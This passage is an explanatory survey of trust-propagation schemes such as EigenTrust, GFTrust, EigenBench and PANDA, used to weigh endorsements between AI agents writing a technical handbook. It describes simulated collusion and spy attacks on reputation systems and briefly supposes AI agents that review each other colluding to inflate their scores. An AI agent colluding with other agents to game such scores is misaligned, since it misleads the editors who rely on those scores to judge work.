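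Exact calculation becomes difficult in large graphs. Every link either holds or fails, so six links have 64 possible combinations and 60 links have more than a billion billion. A program can estimate the answer by repeatedly removing links at random, according to their weights, and counting how often a route from H to D remains. *Understanding Graph-based Trust Evaluation in Online Social Networks* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2016) divides the practical shortcuts into two groups. Some reduce the graph to a few separate chains, which can discard evidence. Others keep the whole graph and treat it as another kind of network, such as an electrical circuit or a system of pipes.

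Even the exact calculation corrects only for overlaps in the graph, and no arrow in the graph shows that A, B and D share a developer.

### GFTrust: trust as water in leaking pipes

GFTrust, the method that Jiang and colleagues propose, handles overlap and path decay together. It models trust as a flow, with H sending one unit towards D. Each link's weight is its capacity, the most trust that can flow through it. The method models path decay as leakage, so each agent between H and D loses a set share of the trust that passes through it. The program fills the shortest chain first, subtracts the capacity used, and then sends what remains along the next shortest chain.

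In the handbook, with 10 percent leakage, the link from H to A can carry 0.9 units. A leaks a tenth, and 0.81 reaches D. The link from H to A is now full, so nothing can flow through B, and D's score stays at 0.81. For E, 0.72 units leave C, but the last link can carry only 0.7, so E scores 0.70. GFTrust is stricter about overlap than the probability calculation, because B's endorsement adds nothing. It lowers scores less for weak links, which cap the flow instead of reducing it in proportion.

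Under this scheme, overlap between chains never raises an agent's score. Jiang and colleagues show in an appendix that the scheme satisfies a rule from earlier research that several recommendations from one source should not count for more than the same number from independent sources. But the scheme adds the flows from separate chains, so with no leakage, two separate chains that each carry 0.5 give a score of 1, or full trust. If each chain instead had an independent 50 percent chance of holding, the chance that at least one held would be 0.75. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that adding flows can make scores too high and suggest increasing leakage to correct this.

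They tested GFTrust by hiding a direct link, predicting its weight from the other links and comparing the two. On 3,168 Epinions users, without leakage, the mean error was 0.248, slightly better than the 0.264 of the best competing method. GFTrust's F-score was 0.65, compared with 0.53 for the best competitor. (An F-score combines the share of "trusted" predictions that are correct with the share of truly trusted people that the method finds.)

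Simple guesses do about as well as GFTrust. Epinions users could only mark someone as trusted or distrusted, so Jiang and colleagues converted these labels into values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Guessing 0.5 every time would give a mean error of about 0.25 on such data. The researchers counted links with values of at least 0.5 as trusted, and 49.8 percent of links qualified. Calling every link trusted would thus give an F-score of about 0.66. GFTrust came close to doing this, since it found 98.7 percent of the trusted links, but only 48.6 percent of the links it predicted to be trusted actually were.

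The results on Advogato, a site where free-software developers certify each other at four levels, have the same weakness. GFTrust had the highest F-score, 0.96, but about 92 percent of the links counted as trusted anyway. Its mean error was the worst of the six methods, at 0.151 compared with 0.085 for the best. Jiang and colleagues attribute the high error partly to the four fixed levels and partly to adding flows together.

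A little leakage reduced the mean error on Epinions but left the F-score about the same. In some settings accuracy began to drop once leakage passed 6 percent, and it dropped sharply at 22 percent. Jiang and colleagues tried four formulas for how leakage might change with distance because they did not know which was realistic. Even perfect accuracy would have shown only that GFTrust can predict whom people say they trust. H wants to know whether D's chapters are correct, but neither dataset records whether the trusted people deserved that trust.

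## One score for everyone: the EigenTrust calculation

Most of the rules in the previous section produce personal scores. H's score for D starts from the agents H trusts, and C, which has endorsed only E, can't calculate a score for D. EigenTrust, which Kamvar and colleagues published in 2003 for file-sharing networks, instead gives each participant one global score that everybody can use.

Using a global score assumes that everyone should reach the same verdict about a user. Massa and Avesani, in *Controversial Users Demand Local Trust Metrics*, found a significant share of Epinions users whom many people trust and many others distrust. No single score can be right for such a user, so Massa and Avesani argue for personal scores. This matters less for a technical handbook, since a solvent's flash point is the same for every reader, and more where readers want different things, such as brevity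 or detail.

### From local ratings to global scores

EigenTrust starts from each peer's own experience. Peer i counts its satisfactory and unsatisfactory downloads from peer j and takes the difference:

s(i, j) = satisfactory − unsatisfactory

A malicious peer could report a rating of a million for an accomplice, so the algorithm turns ratings into shares. It sets negative ratings to zero and divides each rating by the total that the peer gives:

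c(i, j) = max(s(i, j), 0) / (sum of max(s(i, k), 0) over all peers k)

Every peer now has one unit of trust to hand out. With the handbook's weights instead of the counts, H gives 0.9 / 1.7 = 0.529 to A and 0.471 to C. A gives half its trust to B and half to D, B gives all of its trust to D, and C gives all of its trust to E.

To learn about strangers, peer i asks the peers it knows and weights each answer by its trust in the peer who gave it:

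t(i, k) = sum of c(i, j) × c(j, k) over all peers j

For H, this gives 0.265 for B, 0.265 for D and 0.471 for E. Asking friends of friends repeats the same step. The table of all the shares, C (distinct from agent C), has one row per endorser, and Cᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped. Asking for n further rounds multiplies H's own list of shares by Cᵀ n times.

After many rounds, the result no longer depends on which peer started asking, provided that every peer can reach every other and trust doesn't cycle between groups of peers in a fixed order. The scores then satisfy t = Cᵀ t, so each peer's score equals the sum of what its endorsers pass to it. A list of numbers that reproduces itself in this way is called an eigenvector, hence the algorithm's name. Kamvar and colleagues also describe the scores as the result of a random walk through the network. The walker chooses each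 next peer with a probability equal to the share of trust the current peer gives it, and a peer's score is the fraction of time the walker spends there.

This basic version fails when a peer has endorsed nobody, because the walker then has nowhere to go. It also fails when a group of peers endorse only each other, because the walker never leaves. EigenTrust solves both problems with its seeds, the pre-trusted peers. A list p divides one unit of trust among them. Peers without endorsements of their own pass all their trust to the seeds, and in every round a fixed share a of everyone else's trust goes to the seeds too:

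t = (1 − a) Cᵀ t + a p

The a here is different from the a in Jøsang's formulas, which is the starting score. The calculation also begins from p, which usually makes it settle faster.

The formula is a variant of PageRank, the algorithm Google used to rank web pages, in which a page is important if important pages link to it. Standard PageRank divides the fixed share equally among all pages, whereas EigenTrust gives it only to the seeds.

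### The handbook's scores

Suppose a is 0.2 and H is the only seed. D and E have endorsed nobody, so their trust returns to H. The scores change as follows.

| Participant | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H (the editor) | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.576 | 0.388 |
| A (developer X) | 0.424 | 0.085 | 0.085 | 0.164 |
| B (developer X) | 0 | 0.169 | 0.034 | 0.066 |
| C (developer Y) | 0.376 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.146 |
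| D (developer X) | 0 | 0.169 | 0.169 | 0.118 |
| E (developer Z) | 0 | 0.301 | 0.060 | 0.117 |

The scores take about 17 rounds to come within 0.001 of their final values, because the trust keeps returning to H in waves. Kamvar and colleagues needed fewer than 10 rounds for a simulated network of 1,000 peers. Raising a speeds up the calculation. *Jordan Canonical Form of the Google Matrix* gives the general rule for PageRank that the error after k rounds shrinks like (1 − a)^k.

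The constant a also sets the path decay. Substituting the formula into itself again and again gives

t = a p + a(1 − a) Cᵀ p + a(1 − a)² (Cᵀ)² p + …

Each term covers chains one link longer than the term before, so a chain of n links has weight (1 − a)^n. This is the discount γ^k from the previous section, with γ = 0.8. If a were 0, D would have the same score as A, because everything A gives away reaches D, directly or through B.

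D finishes just ahead of E, but the order depends on a. D leads if a is below 2/9 (about 0.22), and E leads if it is higher, because a larger a makes the longer route through B count for less. Kamvar and colleagues require only that a be less than 1. The usual choice for PageRank corresponds to 0.15, which would put D ahead, but that value comes from experience with web pages, so it is a poor basis for deciding whether D or E is the better agent.

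D's lead also depends on B's endorsement. If B had endorsed nobody, D would score 0.069 and E 0.123. The endorsement has much more influence here than in the earlier probability calculation because A gives half its trust to B, and the endorsement determines where that half goes next.

### What the shares leave out

Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge two drawbacks of converting ratings into shares. Shares are relative, so two peers with equal shares may both be excellent or both mediocre. C endorsed only E, so E would have received the same score if C had rated it 0.1 instead of 0.7. Shares also don't distinguish a bad peer from an unknown one. If H checked ten of D's passages and found all ten wrong, H's rating of D would be −10, which the algorithm sets to zero. H's share for D is already zero, so D's score would stay at 0.118.

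They suggest that a peer could correct for its own bad experiences by mixing the global score with its own shares:

personal score = d × (global score) + (1 − d) × (own share)

With d at 0.5, D's score for H falls to 0.059, but E's falls to 0.058, although H has never found fault with E. The mixture helps H prefer agents it has checked and liked, but it still can't distinguish an agent H has found fault with from one H doesn't know.

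Another problem with subtracting failures from successes is that it rewards activity. An agent with 70 good passages and 30 bad ones gets a rating of 40, twice that of an agent with 20 good passages and no bad ones. Traupman (2007), in *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets*, found in simulations that scores grew roughly in line with the number of transactions, so choosing the highest score tends to select the most experienced participant rather than the most trustworthy.

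The final scores also don't show how much evidence supports them. *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty* (Škorić, de Hoogh and Zannone, 2014) tested a related formula on a network of seven participants, in which the last one had 10 pieces of evidence for a claim and 90 against it. The first participant's score for the claim came out at 0.401, on a scale where 0.5 is neutral. With 10,000 pieces of positive evidence and no negative evidence on every link, the score rose only to 0.501, although it should have been close to 1. The formula filled in 0.5 wherever two participants had never dealt with each other, and these default values outweighed the evidence. EigenTrust avoids this particular failure by filling in zero instead.

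Škorić and colleagues propose passing on the evidence itself, as discounted counts for and against. In the first test, one version of this method gave 0.095 belief, 0.859 disbelief and 0.046 uncertainty, close to the original ratio of 10 to 90. *TrustFlow* (2026), a scheme for AI agents, instead replaces the single score with a list of scores for different kinds of expertise and adds negative arrows for agents that moderators have flagged.

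EigenTrust's scores, like Appleseed's, divide up a fixed total, so they aren't probabilities. An editor can at most hope for a correct ranking. *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen, 2004) defines this weaker goal for web pages: of two pages, the one with the lower score should be less likely to be good.

### Six simulated attacks

Kamvar and colleagues tested EigenTrust in simulated networks of roughly a hundred peers, usually including three seeds. Peers requested files, chose a peer from those offering them, and rated the result. Well-behaved peers sent a fake or damaged file 5 percent of the time by mistake. Malicious peers had a strong position because they connected to the ten best-connected peers when they joined and answered a large share of the requests.

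The researchers compared choosing a source at random with choosing it in proportion to its score. Peers with a score of zero still had a 10 percent chance of selection, so that newcomers could earn a reputation. Always choosing the highest-scoring peer worked badly even in a network of 20 well-behaved peers. One peer ended up with almost all the requests it could answer, and it was a different peer in each run. An editor who gives every new chapter to the top-scoring agent could likewise turn one agent's early luck into a much higher score.

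| Attack | What the malicious peers do | Result with EigenTrust |
|---|---|---|
| A, individuals | Send only fakes and give good ratings to others who do the same | About 10 percent of downloads are fake |
| B, collective | Send only fakes and endorse each other in a ring | About 10 percent are fake, compared with 87 percent under random choice, when 40 percent of peers are malicious |
| C, camouflage | Also send some genuine files to earn good ratings | At worst 28 percent are fake, when half their files are genuine |
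| D, spies | One group sends only genuine files and endorses another group that sends fakes | 5,000 fake downloads cost the attackers 400 genuine uploads, compared with over 1,000 for attack C |
| E, throwaway identities | Send one fake, leave and return under a new name | EigenTrust alone does not stop it, but a cost for new identities might |
| F, rare poison | Send one infected file in every hundred | EigenTrust does not address it |

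EigenTrust reduced fake downloads in attacks A and B even when up to 70 percent of peers were malicious. This result assumes that the calculated scores are correct. In the distributed version, several other peers calculate each peer's score and settle disagreements by majority vote, so a collective with more than 40 percent of the network could falsify the scores. H can avoid this problem by running the calculation on one trusted computer.

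Two other features of the simulations are harder to reproduce in a handbook. The seeds were always online and requesting files, so they kept rating many peers directly, while H has had time to check only A and C. Peers could also recognise a fake file after downloading it, but a mistake in a chapter is rarely so easy to spot.

Attack F may be the closest to an editor's worst case. Kamvar and colleagues considered it less pressing because people mostly used file-sharing networks for music and video, where a bad file is a nuisance. An agent that is right 99 times out of 100 would keep an excellent score, even if its one mistake were a dangerously wrong safety limit.

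### Everything starts from the seeds

When the researchers removed the seeds, forming a collective raised the malicious peers' scores considerably. Seeds break up the collective because everyone gives them some trust in every round, and the seeds pass it on only to peers whose files they liked. Kamvar and colleagues therefore warn that no seed must belong to a malicious collective. They suggest choosing very few seeds, perhaps the network's designers, but leave how to choose them to later research.

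In a small graph, the choice of seed can determine who scores anything at all. If C were the handbook's seed instead of H, C would score 0.556 and E 0.444, and all the others would score zero. If A were the seed, A would score 0.472, D 0.340 and B 0.189, while C and E would score zero. EigenTrust's scores are global because everyone agrees on the seeds. H's table is H's personal view, which the other participants adopt.

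*Trust beyond reputation* (2011) criticises this reliance on a few peers whom everyone is supposed to trust. Attackers have a reason to target the seeds, and nothing guarantees that seeds will stay trustworthy. Keeping the seeds' status secret partly addresses the risk of attack. In the simulations, their scores were above average but rarely the highest, so the scores did not reveal which peers were seeds. Secrecy wouldn't help if a seed became careless, or if the seed were an AI agent and its developer replaced the model.

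TrustRank, which Gyöngyi and colleagues designed to combat web spam, has an expert examine a small set of candidate pages, chosen so that the expert's effort has the most influence. The good pages become the seeds of a PageRank calculation. Fewer than 200 good sites were enough to filter out spam from a significant part of an index of 31 million sites. The method relies on the observation that good pages seldom link to bad ones, although spammers sometimes trick people into linking to them by making pages that look useful. It also divides a page's trust among its links, on the reasoning that people who add hundreds of links choose each one less carefully. This may not suit AI reviewers, because a diligent agent that reviews a hundred chapters would pass on as little trust per chapter as a careless one that reviews as many.

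### Spies with perfect files

Attack D exploits the second premise, that good workers are good judges. The spies do flawless work, so EigenTrust also gives weight to their dishonest endorsements. In the 2003 tests EigenTrust still did better than random choice, but later simulations showed how much damage spies could do.

Donato, Paniccia and colleagues repeated the attack in *New Metrics for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, using networks with 100 well-behaved peers and five seeds. When spies and their accomplices made up 5 percent of the network, 10 percent of downloads were fake. The share rose to 39 percent when they made up 25 percent of the network and to 60 percent when they made up 70 percent. When an ordinary collective made up 70 percent of the network, EigenTrust held the share to 15.5 percent.

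The remedy uses the bad ratings that EigenTrust discards. A peer's "badness" is the sum of the negative ratings it receives, weighted by the raters' EigenTrust scores. Its "dishonesty" is the total badness of the peers it has rated favourably. A spy has no badness because its files are perfect, but its dishonesty is high because it rates bad peers favourably. When peers with high values of either measure were avoided, only 2 or 3 percent of downloads were fake, however many spies there were.

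This amounts to keeping separate scores for task trust and referral trust. However, a simple cut-off at the average penalised many innocent peers when attackers were few, though careful tuning kept such errors below 3 percent. The remedy also barely helped against peers that sent fakes but rated others honestly. When such peers made up 70 percent of the network, it reduced fake downloads only from 13 to 11 percent.

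For the handbook, a dishonesty score could identify an excellent coder that approves every patch, without assuming bad intent, but only if someone notices the faulty patches. If no reviewer does, the author's badness score stays at zero, and so do the dishonesty scores of everyone who endorsed it.

### Endorsing in return

Traupman disputes the claim that EigenTrust resists collectives. In simulated markets, a group of users who all gave each other the best possible ratings raised every member's score. A single user could do the same with fake identities. One fake identity measurably raised the attacker's score, and 50 fake identities more than doubled it.

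These findings contradict the 2003 simulations less directly than it may seem. A closed group multiplies trust that enters from outside, but it can't create any. The collective in attack B sent only fakes, so outsiders gave it almost no trust to multiply. An attacker who has earned some real trust is in a much better position. Traupman also measured how far a user could inflate a reputation, while the simulations measured how many fake files reached other people.

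The effect can also arise without an attacker. Suppose D honestly reviews the chapter by B, another agent from developer X, finds it good and endorses B. B and D now endorse only each other, so trust that reaches either of them passes back and forth, making five stops on average before it returns to H. D's score almost doubles, from 0.118 to 0.223, without any new evidence about D's work, and B's rises from 0.066 to 0.223. Both overtake A, which drops to 0.112 although it is the only source of their trust. E falls from 0.117 to 0.079.

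Part of this gain comes from how EigenTrust treats agents that endorse nobody. Before the review, D returned all its trust to H, and now it returns only the fixed 20 percent. E could gain in the same way by endorsing C. The calculation therefore favours pairs of agents that review each other, and an editor who assigns reviews largely determines those pairs.

Traupman proposes two changes. The first, "Relative Rank", compares each participant's score with the best score among participants who have received the same number of ratings, which removes the advantage of simply being more active. In a simulated market where 95 percent of users were mostly honest, refusing to deal with low-ranked users raised the share of successful transactions from 86.6 to 95.6 percent. Relative Rank still left the seeds with too much power, since a seed could create fake identities with high reputations and use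 them to cheat.

The other change, an algorithm called RAW, prevents the random walker from visiting anyone twice before returning to a seed, so trust can no longer circulate between B and D. RAW also lets each user choose the seeds for each query, so no fixed group is permanently privileged. Traupman considers this necessary, citing a proof that someone with fake identities can always exploit a scheme whose scores ignore who the participants are. However, RAW no longer gives one score for everyone, since two users who choose different seeds may again get different scores for D.

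## Where endorsements between AI agents come from

EigenTrust got its endorsements from people who had downloaded a file, opened it and found it genuine or fake. Agents that work on a shared artefact seldom leave such a clear record, so anyone rating them must first decide what counts as an endorsement. The first premise, that an endorsement is evidence of how reliable the named agent is, depends on this decision.

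Current schemes use three kinds of evidence. An agent may have judged another agent's work, given it a job, or vouched for it in a signed statement. In the handbook's trust graph, A's arrow to B comes from a review of B's chapter. In another scheme, the same arrow could mean that A once paid B to draw a diagram, or that A knows who operates B.

### EigenBench: models that judge each other

*EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) uses EigenTrust to rank language models by their opinions of each other. The method is meant to measure traits such as kindness, which have no answer key. Chang and colleagues presented it in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

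The method needs a group of models, a list of criteria (a "constitution") and a set of prompts, which in the main experiment were questions from a Reddit forum. Each comparison has four steps:

1. The program picks a prompt and two models, and both models answer. They don't see the criteria or know that anyone will judge them.
2. A judge from the same group receives the criteria and the answers, without the names of the models that wrote them. It comments on each answer separately.
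3. The judge reads both answers again with its comments and picks the better one or declares a tie. It can give a separate verdict for each criterion.
4. The judge repeats the comparison with the answers in reverse order. If it prefers a different answer this time, the program records a tie.

The last step corrects for a large bias in some judges. Without the separate comments, Claude 3 Haiku chose whichever answer came second in 40 percent of the pairs, and GPT-4.1 Nano chose whichever came first in 42 percent. Commenting first reduced these figures to 26 and 24 percent. Both models are small and older, but if an editor recorded a single verdict from such a judge as an endorsement, it would often reflect the order of the answers.

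The verdicts then have to become weights. Chang and colleagues fit a Bradley–Terry–Davidson model, a standard way to estimate strengths from wins, losses and ties. If s(i, j) is the strength of model j in the eyes of judge i, then

probability that i prefers j to k = s(i, j) / (s(i, j) + s(i, k) + λ(i) × √(s(i, j) × s(i, k)))

Here λ(i) measures how readily judge i declares a tie. A model's strength differs between judges because they may interpret the same criteria differently. Each judge has a list of numbers for how much weight it gives to each aspect of the criteria, and each model has a list for how well it does on them. The program multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products and raises e to the sum to get s(i, j).

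The share of trust that judge i gives to model j is

T(i, j) = (s(i, j) + ½ × λ(i) × sum of √(s(i, j) × s(i, k)) over all other models k) / (the same expression added up over all models)

Suppose a judge gives three models strengths of 4, 1 and 1, and λ is 1. The judge prefers the first model to the second 57 percent of the time, prefers the second 14 percent of the time, and declares a tie the other 29 percent. It divides its trust among the three models in shares of 0.55, 0.23 and 0.23. Each share is the probability that the judge would pick that model's answer as the best of the three, choosing at random if two tied for first place.

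The final scores are the eigenvector of the table of shares, as in the basic version of EigenTrust. Chang and colleagues describe the random walk behind it as a rotating office, in which each judge appoints as its successor the model whose answer it most prefers. No share is exactly zero, so trust can't get trapped in one part of the graph and the calculation works without seeds. The sampling rule also allows a model to judge a pair that includes its own answer, and every model passes some trust to itself.

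An editor can add seeds, however. In one variant, Chang and colleagues replaced a fixed part of each judge's shares with shares calculated from people's verdicts, much as EigenTrust returns a fixed part of all trust to its seeds. They tried this with six models and two people. Even when the people's verdicts had no weight, the models' scores generally fell between the scores the two people would have given.

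### Checking the ranking against an answer key

To check whether such a consensus reflects accuracy, Chang and colleagues applied the method to GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology that has an answer key. Fifteen models answered 448 of the questions. The judges then chose between pairs of answers without seeing the key, and the researchers compared the resulting ranking with the models' accuracy.

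The method put 12 of the 105 pairs of models in the wrong order. This gives a Kendall's tau of 1 − 2 × 12/105, or about 0.77, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. A random ranking would almost never agree this closely. But the agreement is uneven, as the rankings of the eight most accurate models show.

| Model | Accuracy on GPQA | Rank by accuracy | Rank by EigenBench |
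|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 Mini | 84.0% | 1 | 3 |
| Qwen3 235B | 77.5% | 2 | 2 |
| Kimi K2 | 75.8% | 3 | 8 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 72.9% | 4 | 1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 5 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 68.4% | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 64.6% | 7 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 62.1% | 8 | 5 |

Among these eight, 9 of the 28 pairs are in the wrong order. Only 3 of the other 77 pairs are, and the four weakest models are all in the right places. The method is therefore much better at identifying weak models than at choosing between good ones, which is what an editor who has already dismissed the worst agents would have to do.

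The check also barely tests the second premise, that good workers are good judges. EigenBench gives more weight to judges with higher scores, but the scores on GPQA ranged only from 0.048 to 0.076, so the most trusted judge counted for 1.6 times as much as the least trusted. A plain average of the judges' shares might have given nearly the same ranking, and Chang and colleagues did not compare the two.

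The judges also only had to choose between two answer options, which a model can do by solving the question itself, without reviewing anything the way A reviews B's chapter. The result shows that models which agree with their peers on science questions tend to be right, but finding a wrong step in a long, plausible argument is a different skill.

### Do the models judge as people do?

Models' judgements of kindness could be compared only with people's. Seven people, including some of the authors, each judged answers to about 50 prompts on the eight criteria for kindness. Chang and colleagues converted each person's verdicts into shares of trust over eight models, then measured the distance between two judges by adding up the differences between their shares. The average distance was 0.313, both between two people and between a person and a model. They concluded that models approximate human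 judgement about as well as people approximate each other.

The first of these averages includes each person's distance from themselves, which is always zero. Without those zeros it rises to about 0.37, so the people differed from each other more than they differed from the models. This doesn't mean the models judge kindness better than people do. Each person gave only about 400 verdicts, while the models gave around 30,000 between them. Random error adds more distance between two imprecise lists of shares than between an imprecise list and a precise one.

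Chang and colleagues themselves doubt that models that show a good quality are always better at recognising it. They think kind models are probably better at recognising kindness, but plainspoken models may be no better at recognising plain speech. For a technical handbook, this suggests testing the premise separately for accuracy, clarity and any other quality the editor wants the scores to measure.

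In another experiment, they gave each of five models five personas, such as "utilitarian" or "corporate", and had all 25 combinations judge each other on kindness. The persona explained 79 percent of the variation in scores and the underlying model 21 percent. So if B's operator rewrites B's instructions, A's old endorsement may no longer describe B, even though the model is the same.

EigenBench compares two answers to the same prompt, but the handbook's agents are writing different chapters, so H would also have to give several agents the same assignment. Each comparison takes five model calls: two for the answers, two for the comments and one for the verdict. The scores describe an agent's standing within one group, so they may shift when the group changes or some of its members collude. Chang and colleagues tested for both effects.

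### Twelve models that mark each other's work

*Agents-as-Peers* (Margalit, Avram and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler form of judgement that would fit separate chapters more easily. Twelve models each wrote 35 questions, answered all 420, and marked every other model's answers from 1 to 10. In the main version, the judges saw the answers in random order and without names. A model's score was the average of the 4,620 marks it received from its 11 peers. Every judge's marks counted equally, so the method involves no trust propagation.

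The researchers then had the same models mark answers to two existing tests with known solutions. On 264 questions from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, the correlation between a model's average mark and its accuracy was 0.90. On 611 mathematics problems from GSM8K it was 0.87, although most models did so well on these that their accuracy differed little. The models' marks for their own answers correlated less closely with accuracy, at 0.54 on TruthfulQA. The models in EigenBench also rated themselves unreliably. Grok 4 rated its own kindness at 7 out of 7 and came sixth of eight, while Claude 4 Sonnet gave itself the lowest rating and came third.

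The high correlations are for averages over hundreds of answers. One author marked by hand a sample of single answers to the questions that the models had written, and on 540 of these the correlation between the author's mark and the average peer mark was only 0.52. One reason may be that about nine in ten answers were mostly correct, which leaves less variation to explain. The judges also had no web access and did not see the search results that the models could draw on when answering questions about current events. Of the 57 answers that the author marked below 7, 34 had wrong or incomplete information about current events.

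An endorsement based on a review is worth more if the reviewer could check the work. If agent A reads agent B's chapter but can't open the standard it cites, A's approval mainly shows that the chapter sounds right.

Margalit and colleagues also found that showing the models' names raised some models' marks and lowered others'. When the order of answers was fixed, the model whose answer came first received 0.39 points more than under random order, though this may partly reflect which model it was. Agents that review each other in a shared codebase usually see names, because the log records who submitted each change.

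Some judges were also much more generous than others. This hardly affected the ranking, since every judge marked every other model. Correcting for generosity moved no model by more than two places. In the handbook, however, A reviewed B and D, while C reviewed only E. A's marks of 0.9 and C's mark of 0.7 could describe work of equal quality if A is the more lenient reviewer. H could check whether A is more lenient by having A and C review some of the same chapters.

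### Records of jobs

The second kind of evidence is easier to collect, because agents produce it during ordinary work. Hori (2026), in *Agent Quality Graph (AQG)*, a draft submitted to the body that sets internet standards, proposes drawing an arrow whenever one agent gives another a job. The client agent signs a record of the time, the kind of task and the outcome. The weight between two agents is the sum of all their recorded outcomes, with each outcome's contribution halving every 90 days.

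A success counts as 1, a partial success as 0.5, a timeout as −0.2 and a failure as −0.5. A variant of PageRank then turns the weights into scores, and an agent needs at least ten records before its score becomes public. Each kind of task has its own graph, so a good hotel-booking agent doesn't automatically get a high score for scheduling.

This weight rewards activity even more strongly than EigenTrust's ratings do. Suppose agent B completes 60 of 100 recent jobs and fails at the rest, while E completes all 30 of its jobs. Hori's weights subtract half a point for each failure, so B's weight is 60 − 20 = 40 and E's is 30. EigenTrust subtracts a full point, which would put B at 20, behind E. If every job is either a success or a failure, an agent that succeeds more than a third of the time gains weight under Hori's system with each further job, on average.

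The outcomes may also be unreliable. In Hori's example, a travel-planning agent hires another agent to book a hotel room for two nights, then confirms the success itself one second after assigning the job. It can check that a confirmation arrived, but not that the guest will find a room. Similarly, B might accept a diagram for a handbook from D because the file opens. Hori proposes giving more weight to outcomes that both parties sign, but a second signature from the agent that did the work shows only that it agrees the work was good.

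A record of a job is even weaker evidence if it doesn't include the outcome. A may have chosen B because B was cheap, fast or the only agent available. H could learn more from repeat business if A had alternatives and could see how B's earlier work turned out.

The draft was due to expire in November 2026 and reports no test. Its scores would also be hard to interpret, because Hori rescales them so that the lowest-ranked agent gets 0 and the highest gets 1. The best of a group of poor agents would therefore get a perfect score.

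### Records with a topic and a price

*TrustFlow*, which gives each agent a list of scores instead of a single one, also builds its graph from interactions between agents. It takes the text of an interaction and converts it into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts on similar subjects close together. The embedding then determines which part of an agent's reputation passes along the arrow:

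new reputation of j = α × (sum of w(i, j) × f(reputation of i, topic of the interaction) over all agents i) + (1 − α) × T(j) + C(j)

Here w(i, j) is the share of i's trust that goes to j, α is usually 0.85, T(j) is a starting reputation based on what j has published, and C(j) adds outside signals, such as how well known j is on the web. The function f, which has several versions, sorts by topic.

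This addresses the earlier problem in which the chemist C endorsed E's chapter on the law of storing solvents. The real embeddings have 384 numbers, but suppose there were only two, one for chemistry and one for law, and that C's reputation is (0.9, 0.1). The simplest version of f, called projection, passes on only the reputation that points in the direction of the topic. If the chapter is purely about law, E receives C's 0.1 for law and none of C's 0.9 for chemistry, before the other factors in the formula apply.

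But the chapter is about both chemistry and law. If its topic lies halfway between them, projection gives E (0.5, 0.5). E then receives five times as much reputation for law as C has, because projection turns some of C's standing in chemistry into standing in law. Another version, squared gating, multiplies each part of the reputation separately and gives E (0.45, 0.05), which keeps the two subjects in the same proportion as C's. This seems the safer choice for chapters that mix subjects.

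If A paid B for a job, the interaction counts three times as much as an ordinary one before the algorithm converts the weights into shares, while an interaction whose content is hidden counts 0.3 times as much. The argument for giving payments extra weight is that they are costly to fake. A payment shows that A expected the work to be worth its price, which is some evidence of quality, but H may not be able to tell from it whether the work met that expectation.

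The test of *TrustFlow* used 50 agents in eight fields, 70 interactions with readable text, 612 without it, and ten search queries. For each query, it measured how many of the five highest-scoring agents belonged to the right field. The result was usually 78 percent. The best version reached 98 percent on a denser graph when the measure also counted agents for whom the field was secondary. Under the stricter measure, which excluded secondary fields, increasing the number of readable interactions from 70 to 156 raised the result from 68 to 78 percent, so the records helped to identify an agent's field. But nobody graded the agents' work, so a search for a medical agent could have scored 100 percent even if all five agents were incompetent.

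### Vouching for who an agent is

Vouching is closest to the original web of trust. In *PANDA*, Laws and Nita-Rotaru (2026) describe a system in which agents with different operators find each other and form teams without a central registry. They believe it is the first to use a web of trust to govern language-model agents. An agent that wants to join must prove its identity to an existing member through a channel outside the system. The member then signs a certificate containing the newcomer's public key, identity and advertised capabilities, along with the time.

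Each agent chooses a maximum depth, measured in certificates. It trusts everyone it can reach within that depth, starting from itself or from one of the system's founding agents. The certificates have no weights, and trust doesn't weaken with distance up to the limit. If the handbook's arrows were PANDA certificates, H would trust only A and C at a depth of one and all five agents equally at a depth of two.

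A simulation with 1,000 agents measured how far this trust reaches. Every newcomer collected two certificates from randomly chosen members. At a depth of three, an agent that started from itself trusted nearly 100 others, and one that started from the five founders trusted nearly 70 percent of the group. Laws and Nita-Rotaru also report a "precision" above 99 percent, but this is the share of trusted agents that were still running, regardless of whether their answers were correct.

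The certificates verify an agent's identity, but a signed list of capabilities doesn't prove that the agent has them. If B advertises "electrical safety", A's signature records what B claimed and when, but A may never have read anything B wrote on the subject. The certificate helps if H later needs to find B's operator, but it doesn't satisfy the first premise for the quality of B's chapters.

Another of PANDA's experiments did include an unreliable agent, which answered every request with an unrelated search result. PANDA replaced the agent during the task. With one planner directing the team and all agents able to search the whole Wikipedia snapshot, the teams answered 64.0 percent of questions exactly right, compared with 66.5 percent in the experiment without faults. The agent's output revealed the problem, while its certificate would have looked the same as any other agent's.

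### Vouching for an agent's judgement

*ERC-8107* (Bryan, 2025) proposes a registry on the Ethereum blockchain where agents can state how far they trust each other. The proposal was still under review in the autumn of 2026. The registry identifies agents by names such as "alice.eth". An agent can give another marginal or full trust, levels borrowed from PGP, either in general or for one area such as commerce. An agent passes a gatekeeper's admission check if someone can present a chain of endorsements from the gatekeeper to that agent. The chain may have up to ten links, with a default limit of five, and every link must meet a minimum level of trust.

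Suppose the handbook's weights of 0.9 count as full trust and its weights of 0.7 and 0.8 as marginal trust. If H requires full trust, B and D pass and E fails. If H accepts marginal trust, all three pass. As in PANDA, a fifth link counts as much as the first. Unlike in PGP, two marginal endorsements never add up to a full one, so a second reviewer can't raise an agent's standing. This at least prevents H from counting the same evidence twice.

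The proposal also drops PGP's separation between task trust and referral trust. Bryan explains that a single trust level covers both, so A's full trust in an excellent coder would extend to everyone the coder endorses.

Bryan distinguishes between withdrawing an endorsement and refusing to deal with an agent. If H only withdraws its endorsement of A, A can still qualify through someone else H trusts. If H denies A, no chain from H may end at A or pass through it, whatever other agents have stated. H's denial doesn't affect chains that start from another gatekeeper. Separating withdrawal from denial avoids using a zero that could mean either distrust or no opinion.

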